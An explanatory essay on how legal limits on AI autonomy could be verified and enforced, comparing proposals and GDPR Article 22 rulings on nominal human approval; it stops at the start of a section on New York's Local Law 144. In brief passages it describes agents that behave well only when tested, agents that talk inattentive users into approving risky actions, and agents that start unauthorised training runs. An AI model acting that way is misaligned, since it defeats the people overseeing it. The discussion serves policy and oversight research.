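# Verifying and enforcing limits on AI autonomy

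## What an autonomy limit is and why cheating matters

An autonomy limit is a rule, in law or in a treaty, that bans or caps the operation of AI systems without human decisions. The people who propose such limits want AI to assist people instead of replacing them. Their proposals differ in what they would forbid, but cheating could undermine any of them. A company or government that secretly lets its AI systems run without people may pull ahead of rivals who follow the rule, and rivals who suspect this have a reason to break it themselves. A limit therefore holds only if someone can detect cheating and respond in time.

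No treaty in force limits how far AI systems in general may act without human decisions. The closest effort, a round of UN talks on autonomous weapons, ended in November 2026 with a plan for two more years of discussion and no binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### What agents do, and what they run on

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits. For example, a coding agent given a faulty program opens the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again until the tests pass. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it run code, call outside software or message other agents.

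An autonomy limit would restrict *autonomous operation*, in which an AI system chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person deciding each consequential step. Some arrangements allow less autonomy. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a *human on the loop*, the agent goes ahead while a person watches and may intervene. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, drifted from approving to watching. Newer users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so they had not simply stopped watching. These figures cover one company's product and mostly software work.

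A human in the loop can also give only *nominal approval*, a sign-off that involves no real judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this happens when an agent asks for permission so often, and produces so much material between requests, that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Long use of automation also wears down the skills that a reviewer needs. People could thus satisfy a rule that requires a human signature without reading anything.

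All of this happens on chips. *Training* builds a model by using a huge body of text to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters. *Inference* is running the finished model, which an agent does one or more times for every step it takes. *Compute* is the computing power that training or inference uses. Analysts often count it in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the power of one Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI work. A *workload* is a job run on a set of chips, such as training a model or answering customers' requests.

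Rules about AI usually target compute, partly because it is physical. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the best-known advocates of limiting AI autonomy, makes this argument in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his long essay *Keep the Future Human*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work.) Software is hard to control because it can be copied almost for free, sent across borders and changed instantly. AI chips are easier to control because they are expensive, very hard to manufacture and easy to count, and Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium.

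Compute also tracks capability, at least for models of the usual design. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) repeats a rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs by this rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its provider, including technical documentation.

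Training-compute thresholds work less well for agents. Osogami observes that much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from compute spent at inference, which is hard to measure. One run may reuse the stored results of another. Several parties may run copies of the same agent, perhaps without knowing of each other. An agent that keeps learning while it works blurs the line between training and inference. A training threshold also covers only how a developer built a model, and the same model can answer a lawyer's question while she watches or work unattended all night.

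### Reasons for a limit and reasons against

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risk to people grows as they hand more control to an AI system. If an inaccurate model makes one tool call, it makes one mistake. In a multi-step agent, the mistake feeds into the next step, and an agent that writes and runs its own code can open security holes its developers did not foresee. They oppose developing agents at that last level and favor what they call semi-autonomous systems, in which people retain some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The example supports human checks where the checker has independent information, but it is weaker support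 for checks by someone who sees only what the agent displays.

Osogami worries about long sequences of actions. Developers can examine single actions and remove the harmful ones, and short combinations are not much harder to check. But nobody can be as sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe when an agent has optimised it towards a goal. Aguirre sees the worst danger in systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. He would make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for these systems. He would apply lighter rules to systems that lack one of the properties, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or a highly capable general system that only answers questions.

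Opponents of limits point first to what the world would give up. In a report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that does not oppose all limits, lists faster economic growth and new cures among the benefits that could be lost by slowing AI down. It also warns of badly designed measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. Others see value in full autonomy itself, because strong AI could offset human error and irrationality, or because AGI would help with climate change and hunger. In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues reply that they find no clear benefit in *full* autonomy that would outweigh the harms, and that people should still hold some control over AGI if it comes.

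Much of this dispute depends on the factual question of how much of the benefit remains when a person stays in charge. The less that remains, the more a party gives up by obeying a limit and the more it would gain by breaking it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The AI companies' own staff have raised concerns about that reward. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories later passed 1,300. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

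The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the ability to slow down, which they say the world lacks. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the text contains no call for a stop or a pause. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic made supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment.

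Automated AI research is autonomous operation in one field, so a cap on it would be a narrow autonomy limit. The Institute for Progress points out that the letter's signatories gave no specific justification for their claims and that "pacing" could mean many things. Its own version of pacing would set thresholds for particular risky research activities and, once a company crossed one, shift the company's chips and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely. Progress under this scheme might still be much faster than it is today.

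The signatories were most definite about why nobody slows down alone, which is that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game, both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating, yet each does better by cheating whatever the other does. If that model is right, knowing that a rival complies is not enough, because each side still gains by cheating unless it faces a penalty. Aguirre thinks instead that superintelligence would absorb its builder's power, so a cheater would lose along with everyone else. A state that believed this would keep the rule as long as it could be sure that the others did, so reliable checking might be most of what an agreement needs. How much an agreement depends on penalties is therefore affected by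 which model the parties believe, and they may not agree.

### What a cheat gains, and who the cheat is

A *defector* is a firm or state that breaks the limit, usually in secret, whether or not it ever accepted the rule. Its advantage comes from speed and, more importantly, from scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes ten seconds over a step and a person takes thirty seconds to review it. Without the review, the agent works four times as fast. A thousand unreviewed agents take 360,000 steps an hour. One person can review 120 steps an hour, so a firm that obeyed the rule at this volume would need 3,000 reviewers on shift, while the defector would need none.

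Measured gains are far smaller so far. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a setting in which an automated check replaces a person's approval of each action. It reports that business customers who use the setting ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project. Anthropic sells the product, and customers who chose the setting may differ from those who did not. The figure also reflects the removal of only one kind of approval, in firms where people still set the tasks.

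AI research could be different, because a better model can do the next round of research. The evidence is mixed. The Institute for Progress cites Anthropic's benchmarking, which suggests a new and higher trend in capability growth with its recent Mythos models. It also cites independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Removing people also has a drawback, because unreviewed errors accumulate. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether a secret defector would gain a few per cent or a decisive lead.

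What others can do about cheating depends on who cheats. A firm must obey the state where it operates, whether or not it likes the rule. That state can demand its records, search its premises, fine it or close it. But Aguirre warns that developers can generally get round a purely local ban by moving.

A state that has signed a treaty may have agreed to admit inspectors, but no police force has authority over it, and it controls the evidence on its own territory. It could cheat through a military laboratory or by ignoring prohibited work at a favoured company. A state that never signed breaks no promise by exceeding the limit and owes nobody access, so other governments must judge its conduct from outside and rely on pressure. Aguirre treats the United States and China as the minimum parties to any agreement on superintelligence. The two hold a bilateral dialogue on AI, which is far short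 of a treaty.

### Checking and stopping

*Verification* is checking, without relying on a party's word, whether it keeps a rule. *Enforcement* is what others do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. Either can fail even if the other works. For example, an inspector may prove that a state runs forbidden agents but find that no government will act, or a government may have severe penalties ready but never learn whom to punish.

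*Response time* runs from the start of a violation until action against it takes effect, so it includes detection, the argument over whether the evidence is good enough, and the action. A limit protects those who comply with it if the response time is shorter than the time a defector needs to gain a lead that others cannot undo. A year's delay might be tolerable if the defector gains 25%, but might not be if the gains compound.

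Verifiers would start from *declared compute*, the chips that a party reports to them. *Undeclared compute* is any chips it doesn't report, such as those in a hidden data centre. For declared chips, verifiers could ask for records of what ran and a *hash* of each record, a short code computed from it. If somebody alters a record later, it no longer matches its hash, but a match doesn't show that the record was true to begin with.

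In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes the goal of verification as making claims about AI provable, so that both countries could hold back without trusting each other. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification tools and benefits from demand for them. It cites nuclear arms control as the precedent, where technical checks made agreements between enemies possible.

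Autonomy may be harder to verify than warheads or chips, because compute requires chips, buildings and power, while autonomy may be only a software setting. In Claude Code, for example, a user changes how much the agent may do unasked by pressing two keys, and Anthropic made the automated check the default for many subscribers in August 2026 through a settings change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose a system's autonomy deliberately, and that it need not rise with the system's capability. Even Aguirre proposes hard caps on compute (10²⁷ FLOPs in total behind any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOPs per second for running it) but leaves autonomy to liability law and licensing.

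The objection is incomplete because agents need chips, as other software does. A defector can easily hide a changed setting, but running the thousands of agents that would make the change worthwhile takes hardware, which is bulky and draws power. But the same hardware serves supervised users equally well. Amodo gives three examples of claims that verification might prove: that a set of chips does only inference, that the model running on them has passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. A data centre could pass the first two checks even if every agent in it worked without a human decision.

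## Deciding what to prohibit

Inspectors need to know what a rule forbids, and a rule against "autonomous agents" would leave that unclear. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition and that leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. A system that picks its own next step but waits for a person to approve it fits Anthropic's description but arguably not OpenAI's, because it does not act independently.

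Drafters of an autonomy limit have to name something more specific than autonomy. They could restrict the role an agent leaves to its user, the number of actions it takes without human involvement, the functions it performs, the share of a company's work that AI leads, or how fast AI runs.

An invented firm that sells payroll software illustrates how far these rules differ. Its 50 agents run on 400 H100s and write code, test it and release new versions to customers. An agent takes about 400 actions, such as opening a file or running a test, to prepare one release. The firm ships 60 releases a day, and a person approves each one. Two employees share this job, so each release gets at most 16 minutes of review.

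### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang measure an agent's autonomy by how far its developers have designed it to "operate without user involvement". They sort agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user:

1. Operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. Microsoft Copilot is an example.
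2. Collaborator: user and agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any point.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes and may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs something such as a password, or reaches an action that requires a sign-off.
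5. Observer: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

A law could ban level 5 alone, or levels 4 and 5. The payroll agents work at level 4, so only the wider ban would cover them.

An agent's level of autonomy depends on how someone sets it up, so a verifier cannot determine it from the underlying model alone. The three researchers propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party would issue the certificate, for example the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The third party would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to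 renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

They suggest testing agents with an *assisted evaluation*. The tester picks a pass mark, say 80% of a set of tasks, and runs the agent without human help. An agent that reaches the pass mark counts as level 5. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with a person who only grants or refuses approvals, then with a person who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. The payroll agents would stall in the first round, because they stop before each release and nobody answers. They would pass in the second round, which puts them at level 4.

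That result holds only for the copy the tester received. The firm could submit agents that stop before each release and then run agents that do not, and the proposal includes no check on what the firm runs between certificates.

A firm could also comply only on paper, by having another AI approve the payroll releases. The agents would stay at level 4, because Feng, McDonald and Zhang count as a user any "entity, human or AI" that makes the initial request. They define it this broadly because agents often work for other agents. A law would therefore have to require a human approver who is really involved, which courts have already had to judge in other fields. The researchers list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4, and they worry that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually talk an inattentive user into approving risky actions. They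 also argue that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning revenue is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none, which is a reason to doubt that the line between the two levels matters much for safety.

### The number of actions without a person

Osogami would set limits by counting actions instead of describing roles. Each type of agent would have its own autonomy limit, the "maximum allowable length of autonomous action sequences before human intervention is required". A developer would submit this number to a regulator, along with a list of the actions the agent may take and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

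The regulator would raise the limit one action at a time. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, the regulator may treat sequences of T actions as low risk and allow them. After enough experience with T actions, it can raise the limit to T + 1. Other approaches to agent safety depend on judging whether an action is dangerous in the current state of the world. Osogami thinks this is impractical for the most serious risks, because nobody can observe the whole state of an open environment, whereas an agent can easily record its own actions.

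An agent that can choose among 20 actions at each step has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of ten actions, so tests can cover only a small sample of them. Osogami also warns that an agent may behave harmlessly until a certain date, or whenever it recognises a test. A clean record over short sequences cannot rule that out.

How strict a limit is depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting actions with a tangible effect outside the agent, such as calls to other software, and leaving out small internal steps such as generating part of a word. The developer proposes the definition and the regulator reviews it. With a limit of 100, the payroll agents would break the rule if every file edit and test counted, since they take 400 actions before a person sees anything. If only a release to customers counted, they would take one action per approval and comply with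 any limit. For agents that build on one another's work, Osogami would count the whole *action graph*, all the actions that feed into a joint result. Fifty agents that each take 400 linked actions make a graph of 20,000. He has no solution for agents that work together by chance.

A verifier would need complete logs that show each action and mark where a person stepped in. Computers produce such logs easily, and a limit on the number of actions is simpler to check than a rule about a person's role. But a firm can keep the number low without adding any human judgement. An agent can write one long script and run it as a single action, or an employee can press "continue" after every 100 actions, which adds three clicks to each of the payroll firm's releases. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and shut down at the limit. He concedes that malicious operators will find technical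 loopholes, and he relies on legal penalties for them.

### Forbidden functions

Drafters could instead forbid particular functions and leave most agents alone. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the function is selecting and striking targets. In AI development, it is AI improving AI. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, proposed a red line under which no AI system would be able to "improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) takes this red line as its starting point.

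This wording is meant to prevent a specific danger, a research process that speeds itself up while people lose track of it, but its terms are still loose. Clymer and colleagues state the line in two ways, as what a system should be "able to" do and as what it should be "allowed to" do. A verifier could check a ban on the ability by testing the model, but checking a ban on the permission would require looking inside the company at how the developer runs the model. They also write that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. "Assistance" is unclear too, since a researcher who types a one-line request has arguably assisted.

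The red line against AI systems improving other AI systems without approval could apply to the payroll firm, even though payroll software is not AI. The firm's agents might rewrite the instructions and testing tools that its other agents use, and nobody might approve those changes because no customer sees them. The red line forbids this if read literally, but not if read as a rule about training new models.

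To check such a rule, a verifier would have to establish what the work is for. A large training run stands out on a cluster of chips, but an agent looking for a better training method writes code and runs small tests, just as an agent working on payroll does. Weapons pose a similar difficulty, because the same drone with nearly the same software can show a target to an operator or attack it. A company could comply with the red line on paper by asking a researcher to approve each training run its agents designed.

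Clymer and colleagues held a two-day workshop whose 20 participants agreed on two thresholds for automated AI research. A laboratory crosses the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This comparison shows how much a laboratory depends on AI, but no inspector could test it by experiment. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers instead track indicators, including how much code agents write on their own, whether agents can do tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find the agents.

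The second threshold covers agents that could quickly, for instance within a year, improve AI until it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would do so with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Applying this test requires a forecast. Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action, so a legislator could not simply copy them into a law.

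Clymer and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company could break the red line without having decided to, because agents inside it might start unauthorised training runs or use chips meant for experiments to do their own research. They recommend that developers have tools to detect such misuse, and a verifier could at least ask to see those tools work.

### The share of the work that AI leads

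In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can "complete most of the task end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

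Anthropic offers the index as public information, but a government could turn it into a cap, for example by forbidding developers to let AI lead more than half of their research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that policymakers may need to decide whether to require minimum levels of human involvement in AI research, which would have much the same effect. The payroll agents do most of each job while a person supervises, so the firm would break a 50% cap that covered all software work. A cap modelled on Anthropic's index would not apply to the firm, because the index covers only AI research and development.

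Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. A verifier would therefore need to read a company's internal conversations and judge whether a person or the AI led each task. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. Surveying staff is not a reliable alternative. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that drew on a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and METR's own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

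A developer can also easily get under a percentage cap without changing the work. If AI leads 60 of the 100 tasks a developer completes each week, the developer exceeds a 50% cap. Splitting each of the 40 human-led tasks into three lowers AI's share to 60 of 180 tasks, or 33%.

The word "supervises" can apply even when people review very little of what agents do. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Engineers may also check what their own agents produce, but The Decoder reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck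 at Anthropic. Such a bottleneck gives a company a reason to review less, and its records could still show AL4 if it did.

Some measures need less judgement than rating who led. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, one of which is a list of the actions that a company's AI systems may take with and without human approval. Two others are how the company divides its compute among research activities, which could shift towards inference as agents take over, and what share of its research spending goes to compute. An auditor could check these figures more easily, but they are indirect, since compute's share of spending would also rise if chips became more expensive.

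All of this works better with evaluators inside the company. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to its own employees' access. These evaluators could recompute an index from the records, while outsiders can only accept or reject the company's figure.

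### A cap on inference speed

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes "a hard limit on the compute rate of AI model outputs", starting at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which could be checked without reading Slack messages. He estimates very roughly that 1,000 H100s doing inference supply 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the cap equals about 100,000 H100s. Fewer of the newer chips would be needed. He puts 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at about 100 of Nvidia's B200s, worth some $5 million, so about 10,000 B200s, worth some $500 million, would reach the cap.

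The cap applies to each AI system separately, so a verifier has to know where one system ends and another begins. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre draws this boundary by tracing back every computation that could have changed a given output, including computation by other AI models. The trace stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. The system's speed is the compute that goes into the next output divided by the time between outputs. Two agents count as one system if either uses the other's results, and as separate systems otherwise.

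This matters a great deal for large numbers of small agents. Suppose a company owns 300,000 H100s and runs 37,500 agents on them, eight chips per agent, without a person having to decide anything. If all the agents feed their work into joint results, they form one system that runs at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, three times the cap. If they work separately, each runs at 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 12,500 times below the cap, and the company complies.

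An inspector could not tell the two cases apart by counting chips. The inspector would need to know which agents read which messages, and software can hide that as easily as it hides an autonomy setting. Aguirre suggests hardware controls on which chips may connect to each other, and he notes that training a large model requires very fast connections. Those controls would be less effective against agents, which can cooperate by exchanging text over an ordinary network. He also suggests using the total speed of the cluster that runs the model as a rough measure of a system's speed. An inspector could observe that easily, but it can overstate how fast a system is. A data centre with 300,000 H100s that answered separate questions from millions of people would exceed the cap, although no single answer came near it.

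The speed cap limits autonomy slightly when a regulator pairs it with Aguirre's other cap, 10²⁷ total FLOPs behind any output. Leaving aside training compute, a system running at the maximum speed would reach that total in 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. To continue, it would need a person to make a significant change that restarted the count; approval alone would not be enough. The payroll firm's 400 H100s supply 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 1/250 of the speed cap, and would take about 80 years to reach the total, so the firm could dismiss both of its approvers and still comply.

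The cap would also have to fall over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for agents, about 1,000 H100s could do the work of today's 100,000 after five years, because 2.5⁵ is about 98. He therefore wants an international agency that can lower the limit. He designed the cap to prevent superintelligence. *Close the Gates* (2023), an earlier version of his argument, acknowledges that systems below the cap would be very disruptive and pose many risks, which he thought good governance could manage.

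### Tracking the harm or tracking what inspectors can see

| Rule | What a verifier must establish | How to comply on paper only | The payroll firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents above a set user-role level | How people use the agent day to day | An approver signs without reading | Legal if the ban starts at level 5, illegal if it starts at level 4 |
| At most 100 actions without a person | A complete log of actions and interventions | Bundle actions into one script, or click "continue" | Breaks the rule if file edits count, complies if only releases count |
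| No AI improving AI without human approval | What the work is for, and whether the approval was real | Sign off training runs that agents designed | Complies, unless its agents improve each other's tools without approval |
| AI leads at most half of the work | Who led each task | Split human-led tasks into smaller ones | Breaks a cap on all software work, falls outside a cap on AI research |
| At most 10²⁰ FLOP/s per system | How many chips run, and which agents share results | Present cooperating agents as separate systems | Complies, with or without its approvers |

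People who want to limit AI autonomy fear consequential actions that nobody has weighed. Banning certain functions or user roles addresses that fear most directly, but such bans depend on facts that leave few traces, such as the purpose of a piece of code or whether the person who approved it was paying attention. Chips are much easier to find and count, but the count doesn't show whether a person decides anything. Action counts fall between the two. Inspectors can check them against logs, and the counts give some indication of human involvement as long as firms don't pad the logs with meaningless clicks.

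Aguirre's appendixes suggest a way around part of this problem. He treats a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". Under this definition it doesn't matter whether approvals are switched on, and a verifier could test the agent directly. But the rule would cover far more systems. The payroll agents would count as autonomous however carefully the two employees read each release, and so would most coding agents that work in many steps. Banning such systems would also end much of the supervised use that supporters of a limit want to keep.

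Drafters could also combine rules, using a compute threshold to decide whom to inspect and a rule on roles or functions to decide what inspectors look for. Aguirre would require reports on any model that runs above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. If inspections started at the same threshold, the company with 300,000 H100s would have to show who decides what its agents do, but the payroll firm with 400 would not. The threshold would also determine how much unsupervised work could escape inspection. At eight chips per agent, a firm just below it could run about 125 agents, and an actor that spread 100,000 H100s over 101 companies could run 12,500 agents while keeping each company below the threshold.

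## What happened under laws that require a human decision

Several laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, or apply only where software has taken a person's place. Companies subject to these laws have had good reasons to automate anyway. The laws are much narrower than an autonomy limit because they cover decisions about individuals, such as whether to lend them money, hire them or dismiss them. The payroll firm's agents could release software without breaking any of these laws. But court cases under them show what courts accept as a human decision, who notices when there isn't one, and how long a remedy takes.

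### A credit score that decided the loan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

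The word "solely" seems to let a firm easily avoid the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a version of this in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. A lender had turned down a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

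The CJEU rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because lenders relied so heavily on the score, the CJEU held that producing it was itself the automated decision, whatever a bank employee did afterwards. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that binds firms even if nobody invokes it.

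Courts could apply similar reasoning to other cases where human approval is nominal. If the payroll firm's two approvers released whatever the agents had marked as ready, a court could treat the agents' marking as the decision. But the CJEU took the phrase "in almost all cases" from the German court and did not examine how any bank employee worked, so its judgment sets no numerical threshold for excessive deference.

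OQ could see that she had been turned down but not how the decision had been made. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after she complained. The German court still had to examine whether national law provided a suitable exception, as the law firm Heuking explained in *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023).

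### Uber's review team

Uber, the ride-hailing company, had a more elaborate defence because it could point to particular employees who reviewed each case. It had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first flagged suspicious activity using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team then made the final decision, and were supposed under internal protocols to look at facts beyond what the software reported. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the court of first instance accepted Uber's explanation, including its statement that both employees had to agree before an account was closed.

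In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court, 2023). The judges wanted evidence that the review had affected something. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that its risk team in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand. But the judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and based its decision on that conversation. Uber had also not explained how its employees had influenced these three decisions.

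The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed. The judges thought this made real human involvement plausible enough. One conversation therefore determined whether the decision was lawful, and a company could cheaply arrange such conversations to pass the test. An interview shows that a person took part, but the interviewer may still do whatever the software recommends.

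The drivers, a group from London, had the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union, which is help that most people in their position lack. Metikoš notes this support in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a commentary on the Uber judgments and a related one against the ride-hailing company Ola. He criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Drivers need to know how the system works to show that nobody really reviewed their case, but under this limit they are entitled to that information only if nobody did. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information even though the decision was not fully automated.

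The Amsterdam judges got around this difficulty by counting Uber's silence against it. They ordered the company to explain the factors behind its decisions and roughly how heavily each one weighed, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not obeyed the order for two drivers. ADCU, the drivers' union, said the resulting penalties came to €584,000.

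The foundation WIE International has since brought a wider claim, published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website. It alleges that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without human intervention, in breach of Article 22. If the allegations are true, the 2023 ruling on dismissals left much larger automated decisions at Uber untouched.

### How the courts recognised a nominal approval

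Together the rulings give a rough legal test for nominal approval. One sign is that the outcome nearly always follows the software's output, as with the SCHUFA scores. This alone is ambiguous, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree with it nearly every time. The stronger signs in Uber's case were that the reviewers had not spoken to the people affected and that the company could not say what the reviewers had changed.

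Guidelines from European data protection authorities, which Metikoš cites, also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. That would exclude a junior employee who is only allowed to confirm what appears on the screen. An inspector could check authority from job descriptions and system permissions, but competence is harder to establish, and having both does not show that the reviewer used them in a given case.

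The courts did not have to establish what a reviewer was thinking, because the GDPR requires the firm to demonstrate that it complies. A rule on AI autonomy could place the same burden on companies, so that a company without evidence of real review would lose. This would give companies a strong reason to keep records, but they would write those records themselves.

### Attempts to loosen Article 22

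In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the package, objected that the new Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states took up the proposal early in 2026, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text dropped the change to Article 22. No amendment to the EU's Article 22 appears to have passed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that EU lawmakers handled amendments to the AI Act separately and faster, so progress on those amendments is not evidence of progress on Article 22.

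Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has since changed the rule on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow most solely automated decisions if the firm provides safeguards, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". It thus put the idea behind the Uber ruling into statute while relaxing the ban that idea applied to. A limit on AI autonomy would face the same pressure, and a government could weaken it openly even if no firm broke it.

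### New York employers who decided they were not covered

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited for race and sex bias every year, to publish the results and to notify applicants. It does not require a person to make hiring decisions, but the duties depend on how much the software replaces human judgement, so the law is a useful test of what happens when firms classify themselves.

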